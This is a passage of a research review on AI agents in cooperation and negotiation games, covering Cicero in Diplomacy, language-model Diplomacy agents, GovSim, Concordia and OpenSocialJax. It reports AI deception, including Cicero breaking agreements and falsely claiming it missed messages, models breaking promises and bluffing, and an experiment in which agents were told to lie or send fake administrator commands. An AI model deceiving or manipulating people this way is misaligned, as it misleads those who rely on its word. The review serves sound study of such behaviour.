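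Wongkamjan's team also ran 24 games with people. Each had two to four human players, who knew they were facing a program, and Cicero controlled the other powers. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. It also finished with more centres than people did, on average, when playing each of the seven powers. The averages were 7.9 for Cicero and 1.0 for people as Austria, but only 4.1 and 3.9 as Italy.

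*More Victories, Less Cooperation* measures deception and persuasion using a program trained to extract proposed moves from messages. The researchers counted a *broken commitment* when a player said it would make a move but left it out of its final orders. They counted *persuasion* when a player adopted a suggested move that it hadn't been planning before the conversation. To learn the original plans, they had people enter provisional orders before each negotiation and took Cicero's from its recorded intents.

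| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Cicero to a person** | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| **Cicero to Cicero** | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| **Person to Cicero** | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| **Person to person** | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People persuaded one another about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them, although people and Cicero each tried in about 8% of their messages. This result and the 180 silent and talking games support the researchers' conclusion that Cicero's strength lay mostly in its strategy. However, persuasion is an incomplete measure of cooperation. If two allies already want the same moves, neither has to change its plans, so even a very successful alliance may contain no persuasion.

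The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. When the researchers checked a sample, only 51% of the cases the program had flagged were actual broken commitments, and it had missed 29% of the actual ones. Cicero's rate with people is based on 53 flagged messages, and the rate between people is based on 35. If the program misclassifies people's informal messages more often than Cicero's, the real difference could be smaller or reversed.

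Players also labelled the messages they sent and received. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, even though the program found fewer broken commitments from Cicero. They may have distrusted Cicero because they knew an AI was playing, and by the end of a game they could identify it fairly well. They were also poor judges of lies, spotting only five of the 45 that people admitted telling one another.

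People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. The paper gives rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but it divides both counts by the total number of messages that people sent. Dividing by the number sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5% and 2%, which is still a clear difference. The researchers think people saw less risk in lying to a program that they didn't expect to hold a grudge.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

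Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, rejects this description. It argues that making an honest commitment requires meaning it at the time and then keeping it, and it gives examples of Cicero failing to do each. In one game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite an agreement between them, then said it had expected Russia to betray it.

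The two sides are partly using different standards. Cicero's messages are meant to match its plan when it sends them, but it can change the plan afterwards. It can sincerely promise support, receive a message from someone else, find a better move and attack the player it promised to help. In that case it meets only the first half of the survey's definition.

In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, says it also often stopped writing to players when it planned something they would dislike. By his account, the language model produced messages that were honest about the plan, and the filter rejected them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's chances. Cicero therefore misled people by staying silent, though nobody had designed it to.

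On the next turn, Cicero often apologised and claimed that it hadn't seen the player's message in time to change its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't use it twice on the same player. It was false in the ordinary sense, since Cicero takes account of each message it receives. Cicero's intents contain only orders, so the system for matching messages to plans couldn't check a statement about why Cicero had acted as it did.

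The filters were imperfect even for statements about orders. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter for contradictions with Cicero's intent caught 65% of them. Some of Cicero's false statements were therefore probably mistakes by the language model rather than planned. To show that Cicero never meant to keep a particular promise, one would have to compare the message with its intent at that moment, which can be logged.

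"Largely honest" is a fair description of how Cicero talked about its current plans, especially compared with human players, but it is misleading about whether people could rely on Cicero. The survey's examples establish that Cicero broke agreements and said false things despite its developers' efforts, but because the examples were selected, they can't show how often this happened. The rates in the 24 later games suggest that Cicero broke commitments no more often than people did, though those rates are only as reliable as the program that counted the broken commitments.

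### Changing the rules to reward peace

Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map and the orders but changes the goal. Every winter, each player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and players try to collect as many points as they can. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and reaching 18 centres no longer wins it.

With these changes, everyone can gain. Suppose France and Germany each have five centres and five units, so neither receives any points. If both disband four units, each gets 4 points a year and no other player loses anything. But France might keep all its units and take the centres that Germany no longer defends.

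Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified map with at least six players. They proved that it has equilibria in which all players disarm and would join in punishing anyone who attacked. Disarming earlier gives every player more points, but the threat of punishment works only if enough time remains to carry it out. If everyone disarms exactly two years before the end, a player can rebuild its army and profit before the others can respond.

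The researchers measure cooperation by multiplying the seven players' average points per year and taking the seventh root. If everyone gets 3 points a year, the result is 3. If six players get 3.5 and the seventh gets nothing, the total is still 21 but the result is 0. A group therefore can't score well by sacrificing one player, as it could with a simple average.

The experiments used language models from 2023, with the same model controlling all seven powers. Each game lasted ten years and had three rounds of messages per turn. GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also scored higher than players who chose their orders at random, but many of the other models did no better than random or worse. Each model played only five games, and the weaker models had trouble producing valid orders, so their low scores don't necessarily reflect an unwillingness to cooperate.

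GPT-4's success depended on having peaceful neighbours. The researchers built an exploiter that played like GPT-4 until the other players had disarmed to a total of ten units or three years had passed. It then switched to a no-press agent trained for conquest, before returning to GPT-4's style of play to disarm and collect its points. A single exploiter did better than it would have by cooperating, but seven exploiters did worse than seven ordinary GPT-4 players, which is the pattern of a social dilemma.

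The GPT-4 players often kept disarming next to an obviously aggressive neighbour and describing its motives as peaceful. They rarely organised a joint defence. In this respect they resembled the prosocial agents in Melting Pot's orchard. Unlike GPT-4, Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents responded reliably to betrayal, but they did so by following a rule that the researchers had written.

Players also took far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. This shows that the models responded to the new rules, which reward players for having fewer units, but not that they had become better at making or keeping agreements.

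### Language models without special training

Duffy and colleagues built software for ordinary language models to play Diplomacy. It gives each model a written description of the board, including nearby enemies and every legal move, along with the model's private diary and its record of who is a friend or an enemy. The models exchange three rounds of messages before each set of orders.

In their main test, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score was the number of years France survived plus its final number of centres, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 came second with 40.6. France is the easiest power to play, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues' results, and surviving to 1925 was enough to earn 25 points.

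These models made basic errors, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, which may well make fewer such errors.

The comparison of o3 and Kimi-K2 helps test whether good cooperators make good players. With messages, o3 led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.79). Its lead grew to 3.1 points without messages (*p* = 0.021). In the games with messages, other players stayed unusually friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these friendships held o3 back because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

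If they are right, a standard Diplomacy score penalised o3 for being a loyal ally. But the evidence is weak, because the two leads differ by about 2.5 points and each model's score with messages had a margin of error of more than 3 points. Kimi-K2 might also have gained something from negotiating that o3 didn't. A more direct test would be to find turns when o3 could safely have taken an ally's centre, and compare how often it did so with and without messages.

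The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of promises broken.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To stay neutral** | 10% | 23% | 25% | 30% |
| **Not to attack** | 19% | 29% | 34% | 49% |
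| **To join an attack** | 60% | 78% | 62% | 62% |
| **To support a unit** | 66% | 76% | 74% | 72% |

Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash 35%, and Kimi-K2 was less reliable with every kind of promise. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, which all the models often failed to carry out, but this explains only a little of the difference. Kimi-K2's rates in the table imply that it would still have broken about 48% if it had made the same mixture of promises as Gemini.

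These broken promises should not all be read as betrayals. A player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but supporting a unit requires a correctly written order that matches the ally's order. Models frequently got support orders wrong, and the judge also counted failing to act as breaking a promise. A model that tried to help but wrote an invalid order could therefore look the same as one that had lied. Checking whether the model had attempted the promised order would separate many of these cases.

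The percentages also can't be compared with Cicero's. Duffy and colleagues divided broken promises by all promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divided broken commitments by all messages, most of which may not have contained a promise.

### Instructions, role-play and honesty

Diplomacy allows lying, and a language model playing it is playing a character. People don't usually call a poker player dishonest for bluffing, and a model that deceives the player controlling Germany may still be truthful when someone asks it for medical advice. The model's instructions can also change how it plays the character.

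Duffy and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by rewriting the instructions to encourage attacks. The most forceful version told models that their units were conquistadors and that holding still never wins. With it, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that told units to hold fell from 59% to 24%, and Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning three games in ten to nine in ten. The same model could seem timid or aggressive depending on which version it was given. The main comparison of models used simpler instructions to reduce this problem, but even those tell a model to play a game about conquest.

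Another experiment made every other power Turkey's enemy and told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Depending on the trial, the model was told to reason with them, apologise sincerely, appeal to fairness or empathy, lie, or send a fake command from an administrator. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals. The fake command worked about as often as the best of the other methods, and improved relationships by more than twice as much. These results are useful evidence that Mistral-Small, which played all six targets, was easy to manipulate, but they don't show that the models playing Turkey were inclined to lie, because they were instructed to do so.

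An agent's behaviour can also depend on how strong its opponents are. Kimi-K2 was aggressive towards weak players and much more restrained against strong ones. An agent that seems trustworthy among equals might therefore behave differently when it has an advantage, which is also when the Learned Deviator broke its contracts.

More recent models have deceived opponents without being told to. *Age of LLM*, a two-player war game with hidden information, gives models little more than the rules and lets them exchange non-binding messages. According to *Age of LLM* (2026), 28% of the messages that losing players sent near the end contained threats they couldn't carry out. Models announced that they were building a missile silo only 14% of the time, compared with 41% for tanks. They may have been hiding the silos, or may just have forgotten to mention them. GPT-5.5 did best, winning or drawing all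 seven of its matches. Because the game has only two players, they can't ally against a third, so bluffing in it is quite different from betraying a partner in Diplomacy.

Researchers could learn more about a model's honesty by keeping the game fixed and changing only the model's instructions, telling it that lying is allowed, telling it to keep its promises, or not mentioning the subject. If it broke promises only when told that it could, the instructions would explain most of its behaviour. If it kept breaking them after agreeing to be honest, that would be more worrying. The diaries in Duffy and colleagues' software might also help distinguish a lie from a change of mind, by showing what the model was planning when it made the promise. But the model writes its diary as part of the game, so its orders would still be better evidence.

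## Language-model agents sharing a resource or a public good

Language models playing Diplomacy compete for territory, so when one power gains, another usually loses. When agents share a river, an orchard or a fund against disaster, the whole group can gain or lose together, but each agent is tempted to leave the work or the restraint to others. Since 2024, researchers have put language models into several such games, including versions of Melting Pot's Clean Up, where apples grow only if players clean a river, and Commons Harvest, where an orchard dies if players pick it bare.

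### What a language model already knows

A reinforcement learning agent starts training with no prior knowledge, and researchers control everything it experiences. A language model, however, has been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first move. That text almost certainly includes explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, the standard story of herders who ruin a shared pasture, and it may include papers about Melting Pot. The model may therefore recall a good strategy instead of working one out.

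Melting Pot's claim to test agents with unfamiliar partners is weaker for a language model. Researchers can make sure that the model has never played with a particular partner, but free riders and players who never forgive appear often in the literature it was trained on.

A language model also can't see a map or remember earlier moves unaided. A surrounding program, often called a harness, describes the model's surroundings in text, lists its possible actions, carries out the one it chooses and selects which past events to show it. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

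*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) shows how much the harness matters. Mao and Perrault first had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, choose basic actions in Clean Up, such as turning or firing the cleaning beam. The prompt told each agent where it stood, which way it faced and where the nearest dirt was. In 5,250 decisions, the model fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time, which might look like strong cooperation to someone who counted only its actions, but it never turned towards the dirt and so earned nothing.

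The researchers then replaced the basic actions with a menu of short tasks, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and used ordinary code to handle the walking and turning. With this menu and further training, the agents played competently. But every agent received the team's reward, so none could gain by free riding, and the results concern teamwork more than social dilemmas. Reward was also a poor measure of cooperation. In one two-player cooking game, a team scored well because one agent did everything while the other stood idle. In Commons Harvest, the agents learned to keep patches of apples alive for longer, but their reward barely rose.

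### The first trials

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest. Their harness translated the game into text and gave the agents short-term and long-term memory. The agents showed some inclination to cooperate but weren't good at it.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river, with no map to navigate. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a modified version of the game, gives the rules. The pool holds up to 100 units. In each of at most 12 rounds, every agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever is left then doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units.

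If five agents take 10 units each, they leave 50, which doubles to 100, so they can repeat this every round and collect 120 units each. If they take 11 each, the pool starts the second round at 90, the third at 70 and the fourth at 30. They use it up in the fourth round, having collected 39 units each.

Agents in GovSim normally talk between rounds. Some also receive a hint about what would happen to the pool if everyone took as much as they are about to take. Even so, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from models not reasoning through the long-term effects of taking too much.

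Later evidence is mixed on whether better reasoning helps agents cooperate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also describes SanctSim, a public-goods experiment in which agents could pay to punish free riders. Reasoning models more often declined to pay for punishment and were more often free riders themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by doing so.

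A newer version of GovSim lets five agents write rules for their fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Some of these rules removed members from the group, so rejecting them isn't clearly a failure to cooperate. More reasoning time for the models and a starting reserve for the group each helped somewhat.

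### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot's organisers withheld the test partners from the agents being tested. A contest in late 2024 did the same in five text-based worlds (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). In Concordia, agents describe their intended actions in ordinary English, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens.

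| World | Situation |
|---|---|
| **Pub Coordination** | Friends with different favourites try to choose the same pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| **Haggling** | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Workers choose each day between striking for higher wages and earning their usual pay |
| **State Formation** | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their elders need support at home |
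| **Reality Show** | Contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt |

Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the program around it. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then ran their agents on 14 new ones with background players that the teams hadn't seen. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The new scenarios differed in time, place and number of players but came from the same five worlds, so the teams knew the kinds of problem in advance.

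The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains to share with others. A language model awarded points according to the outcome, and the organisers rescaled them so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. This scale avoids a weakness of Melting Pot's normalized scores, which depended on how well a comparison agent happened to play, but it relies on the language model judging the outcome sensibly.

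The average score was 0.426. Agents came close to the maximum in one scenario and did poorly in most of the others. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring any of five abilities: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries stood out mainly for persuasion, and the worst were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some agents lost track of their goals or behaved selfishly although their program included instructions to cooperate.

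Only five entries did clearly better than a standard baseline, the "rational agent". The five entries with the highest Elo ratings, which are calculated much as in chess, then played against one another and the baseline. The entry that had come fourth in the earlier round won, and the one that had come first now had the lowest rating of the six, though other ways of scoring the results put it fourth, ahead of the baseline. With so few agents, some of this could be chance, but it suggests that agents that do well with partners written by the organisers won't necessarily do well with other teams' agents.

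Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes produced text that made no sense in the game, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final test. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may have fitted their programs too closely to the practice scenarios, which was also possible in Melting Pot.

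### Hidden rules in OpenSocialJax

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *OpenSocialJax*. They changed the partners and added hidden rules to Clean Up and Commons Harvest, so that remembering the original games isn't enough to play well. Guo also led the work on SocialJax, the faster version of Melting Pot's social dilemmas.

In OpenCleanup, the dirt in the river comes in five colours and three shades. Players have to turn dark dirt into medium dirt, then into light dirt, and only then can they clear it. Each step needs a different tool, which a player makes by picking up two basic tools in the right order. There are four basic tools and therefore 16 ordered pairs, of which seven do something. The game assigns the seven effects to pairs at random, which gives

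16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600

possible sets of rules.

In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. For each colour, one stage is worth the most points and one, possibly different, lets the apple grow back fastest. Players discover the values by eating apples. There are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sets of rules. Apples that nobody picks eventually rot. Rotted apples, unlike picked ones, grow back even with no other apples nearby.

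The social problem varies less than one might expect from these large numbers. Changing which pair of tools clears red dirt gives agents something new to discover but doesn't affect who should do the cleaning. Agents can also read much of the dilemma in their prompts. The OpenCleanup prompt names the game as Clean Up and says that cleaning helps everyone while apples go to whoever reaches them first. The OpenHarvest prompt says that a patch picked bare will produce nothing more.

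Five agents play together for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and hidden rules stay the same throughout, so agents can use what they learned in earlier trials. They can't communicate or see one another's scores. The harness shows each agent its surroundings, keeps a record of the rules it has discovered and summarises earlier trials. Each agent also writes notes, which it shortens to a list of lessons and plans for the next trial. According to the prompt, only an agent's own apples count towards its score.

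Guo and colleagues tested eight models, first in teams of five copies of the same model. The table shows how early a team ate its first apple in OpenCleanup once it had some experience, and how its cleaning changed between the second trial and the fifth. The last three columns cover OpenHarvest.

| Model | First apple, trials 2–5 | Change in cleaning | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Points per agent |
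|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Step 47 | Slight fall | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| **GPT-6-Sol** | Step 74 | Fall | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | Step 179 | Fall | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| **GPT-6-Luna** | Step 94 | Fall | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | Step 188 | Fall | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | Step 153 | Slight fall | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | Step 257 | Rise | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
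| **Gemma 4 31B** | Step 75 | Stays high | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

The models learned from experience. In the first trial of OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 31% of its steps exploring, and its teams ate their first apple at step 157 on average. In later trials it spent 1% exploring. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but several then got worse.

### Fewer cleaners

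To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculate an effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + *s*₄² + *s*₅²)

Here *sᵢ* is agent *i*'s share of the dirty tiles that the team cleared. The table gives some invented examples.

| Tiles cleared by each agent | Team total | Effective number of cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 5 |
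| 50, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 5 |

This number tended to fall over the five trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was slow to learn the tools. The fall could reflect free riding or a division of labour, since a team may work better with two full-time cleaners and three harvesters, so the researchers also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earning about as much as before, or more, which suggests a division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which looks like free riding.

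The effective number may also understate how many agents were helping, because it counts only tiles that an agent finally clears. In one trial, a GPT-6-Sol agent saw agent D clear 12 tiles, while E turned 11 from medium to light and C turned 4 from dark to medium. D could have cleared few of those 12 tiles without E and C. The team had one effective cleaner when only cleared tiles were counted, but about 2.6 when every useful shot counted equally.

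The agents' notes help explain the free riding. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without going near the river, and noted that putting the orchard first had worked well. Another copy of the model on the same team cleared 49 tiles and ate nothing. Agents see their own apples but not how cleaning helps the rest of the team, so a free rider can easily conclude that harvesting is the better job and carry that lesson into the next trial. Unlike agents in Melting Pot's tests, these agents could learn between episodes, and one thing they learned was to let others clean.

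### The orchard

Every team in OpenHarvest used up its orchard before the end of the trial. Most models stripped it early each time and did little better than a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can. Claude Opus 5.5 made its orchard last much longer. One of its agents wrote "Never take the last 3 of a patch" after seeing a patch die in the first trial.

The Claude teams' orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents wrote that it wasn't worth leaving apples to regrow because others would take them. This was a reasonable judgement for each agent, but it made the problem worse for all of them because the others were copies of the same model reaching the same conclusion.

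Much of Claude's higher score came from eating apples at their most valuable stage. An agent can do this without trying to preserve the orchard, so restraint explains only part of the advantage. Claude agents ate about 16 apples each, compared with 13 to 15 for agents using the other models (points per agent divided by points per apple). By the end, most of the other models had discovered a similar share of the apples' values, but they used that information less.

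Newer models are far more capable of playing these games than the models in the 2024 trials. They can find their way around, discover rules by experiment and explain in their notes why overpicking ruins an orchard, but they still depleted the resource in OpenHarvest. Comparing this result directly with GovSim's would be unfair because GovSim's agents could talk. Agents in OpenHarvest had no way to agree to leave three apples in each patch or to ask why another agent had taken the last one.

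### One cooperator among different models

In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash each controlled one agent in the same team. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after noticing that another agent never did. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except the all-Claude team. Claude earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

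Claude's cleaning in OpenCleanup is not clear evidence of generosity, because a selfish agent might have done the same. Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each game by telling some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector did when nobody cooperated, because no apples grow without cleaning. The game therefore gives agents a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, as Chicken does, and cleaning can be the best response to partners who won't clean. Replacing Claude's agent with one that stops cleaning, and checking whether the replacement earns more, could show whether Claude was giving anything up.

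In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators however many others cooperated, and Claude gave up its restraint. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams of the weaker models did. After one trial, Claude's agent wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Agents could use a beam to send a rival away for 12 steps, but Claude's agent also noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice hadn't stopped it. A single agent can't keep four others from picking apples, although it can clean a river for everyone.

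These results come from three sets of hidden rules per game, with five trials on each. The trials aren't independent, because agents carry their notes from one to the next. In the mixed teams, each model played from only three of the five starting positions. The models also ran with different settings. DeepSeek, for example, ran without its reasoning mode. The broad pattern is probably real, since it appeared with many models, but small differences between models mean little.

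### Contributing when there is nothing to gain

An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat behave identically when each plays against a copy of itself. Researchers can tell them apart only by changing the partner or the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) changes both, using a game introduced earlier to study how groups make decisions about climate change.

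Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with probability *p*. A player who contributes *x* in total therefore expects

40 − *x* if the pool reaches 120, and (1 − *p*) × (40 − *x*) if it doesn't.

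An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

| Risk of catastrophe (*p*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each player's expected payoff if nobody contributes** | 40 | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| **Each player's payoff if everyone contributes 20** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A group that cares only about its average payoff should contribute nothing if the risk is below 0.5 and exactly the target of 120 if it is above 0.5. At high risk the game resembles the Stag Hunt, because nobody contributing is also an equilibrium. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 0.9, and none did at 0.1.

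The researchers tested five inexpensive models that a company might use to run many agents. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The table also shows results at zero risk with a reworded prompt that told the agents only their own payoff mattered.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | The same, when only own payoff matters | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
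|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 26% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 57% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. A very cautious player might do this even when the risk is small. But four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which helps nobody. Success rates would not have shown that Gemini reached the target exactly while Grok kept contributing long after the pool was full.

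Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six copies doing this contributed 108 units in total, almost half their money, and still missed the target.

Some of this behaviour probably comes from the instructions. The standard prompt included the statement that the group "must" reach the target and gave agents no goal of their own, so a model that contributed at zero risk may have been following instructions. Replacing such phrases with neutral wording made little difference, but adding a selfish goal nearly eliminated zero-risk contributions by Claude Haiku and Gemini and greatly reduced those by Qwen. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions changed much with the level of risk, from 7.7 units at a risk of 0.1 to 20.1 at 0.9.

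When the researchers separately asked Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna whether contributing or keeping their money would pay more on average, the models usually answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed the same. A model's explanation of a game is therefore weak evidence of how it will play.

Agents can also do the reverse, cooperating while giving selfish reasons. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the actions, stated reasons and messages of 11 models in 24 games separately, and found some such cases. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the reasons, and a stated reason may not be what produced the action. The notes in OpenSocialJax are somewhat better evidence because the agents read them before making later choices.

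### Responding to partners

Huynh and colleagues next paired one copy of each model with five simple scripted players. When all five never contribute, the pool can't reach 120, because the model has only 40 units. When all five always contribute 4, they reach the target without the model. In both cases the best response is to give nothing, but no model did so consistently. The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted players, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share they usually gave anyway.

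A player can't know at the start that its partners follow a script, so a few early contributions are reasonable. Contributions after the outcome is certain are harder to justify. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen contributed an average of 12.1 units after the target had become unreachable. With partners who always gave 4, Grok contributed 16.2 units after the group had reached the target. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these late contributions.

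The paper's title overstates the result slightly, since several models did respond to their partners. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 4.5 units when the others always gave 4, and Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped contributing once the outcome was certain. When partners gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. However, the models seldom responded to their partners in the way that would have earned them the most.

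Always giving an equal share works well when every agent does it, but the group misses the target if one agent gives less. If five Gemini agents give 20 units each and one Qwen agent gives 18, the pool holds 118, 2 short of the target, and everyone faces the catastrophe. Groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it. Claude Haiku agents usually gave slightly more than their share, so they could make up for one Qwen agent's shortfall.

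The Qwen agent still does better than its partners in such a game, because everyone faces the same risk and it has kept more money. In a simulation where agents tended to copy whichever model was earning more, Qwen spread most in a population of six. At a risk of 0.9, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed into many different groups, Gemini spread most at moderate and high risk. Someone who compares agents only within a single group and keeps the highest earner could therefore choose the one that makes groups fail.

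## Does cooperation from small games carry over?

Tit-for-tat keeps two self-interested players cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so one might expect an agent that has learned something similar to cooperate in a larger world too. The argument goes like this:

1. A strategy sustains cooperation in the repeated two-player game.
2. The larger game gives its players the same incentives.
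3. The strategy will therefore sustain cooperation in the larger game.

Tit-for-tat satisfies the first premise if another round is likely enough. The second premise can fail even when two games look alike. For example, Guo and colleagues found that a lone cooperator in OpenCleanup can earn more than a player in a group of defectors, which makes the game closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that stops cleaning to punish free riders may therefore hurt itself.

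The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because tit-for-tat also depends on four things that the two-player game provides automatically:

- Players can recognise a defection.
- They know who defected and can punish that player alone.
- They rarely make mistakes.
- Their partners understand what the punishment is for and how to end it.

In the two-player game, a player sees its partner's last move and has only one partner to blame. Blame is harder to assign in Clean Up, because an agent sees only part of the map and can't always tell a free rider from a player who has just finished a turn cleaning the river.

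### Tit-for-tat with six players

Huynh and colleagues programmed some of the scripted partners in their climate game to follow a group version of tit-for-tat. Each gave 2 units in the first round and then 0, 2 or 4, whichever was closest to the average the other players had given in the previous round.

With two players, this would mean copying the other player. With six, suppose that one player gives nothing and the five copiers give 2 each. Each copier sees four contributions of 2 and one of 0, an average of 1.6, and the closest amount it can give is 2. The copiers therefore keep giving 2, and the free rider can give nothing for the whole game.

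Allowing smaller changes would create a different problem. If the copiers could give exactly the average, their contributions would fall by a fifth every round, from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28. This would punish the free rider, but also the five players who had done nothing wrong.

### How mistakes add up

A group could instead contribute until somebody fails to, and then stop for good. In the earlier five-player example, a contributor gives up 2 points and all five players get 1 point each. A player who keeps contributing therefore gets 3 points a round, while one who free rides gets 4 points once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is the better choice if the chance of another round is more than one quarter.

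The threat is strong enough to deter free riding, but it makes the group very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose each of *N* players intends to contribute but accidentally fails to in 1% of rounds. If the players' mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody slips in a given round is

(1 − 0.01)^*N*,

and the first slip comes, on average, in round

1 / (1 − 0.99^*N*).

The table compares a pair with groups the size of those in Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest.

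| Number of players | 2 | 7 | 16 |
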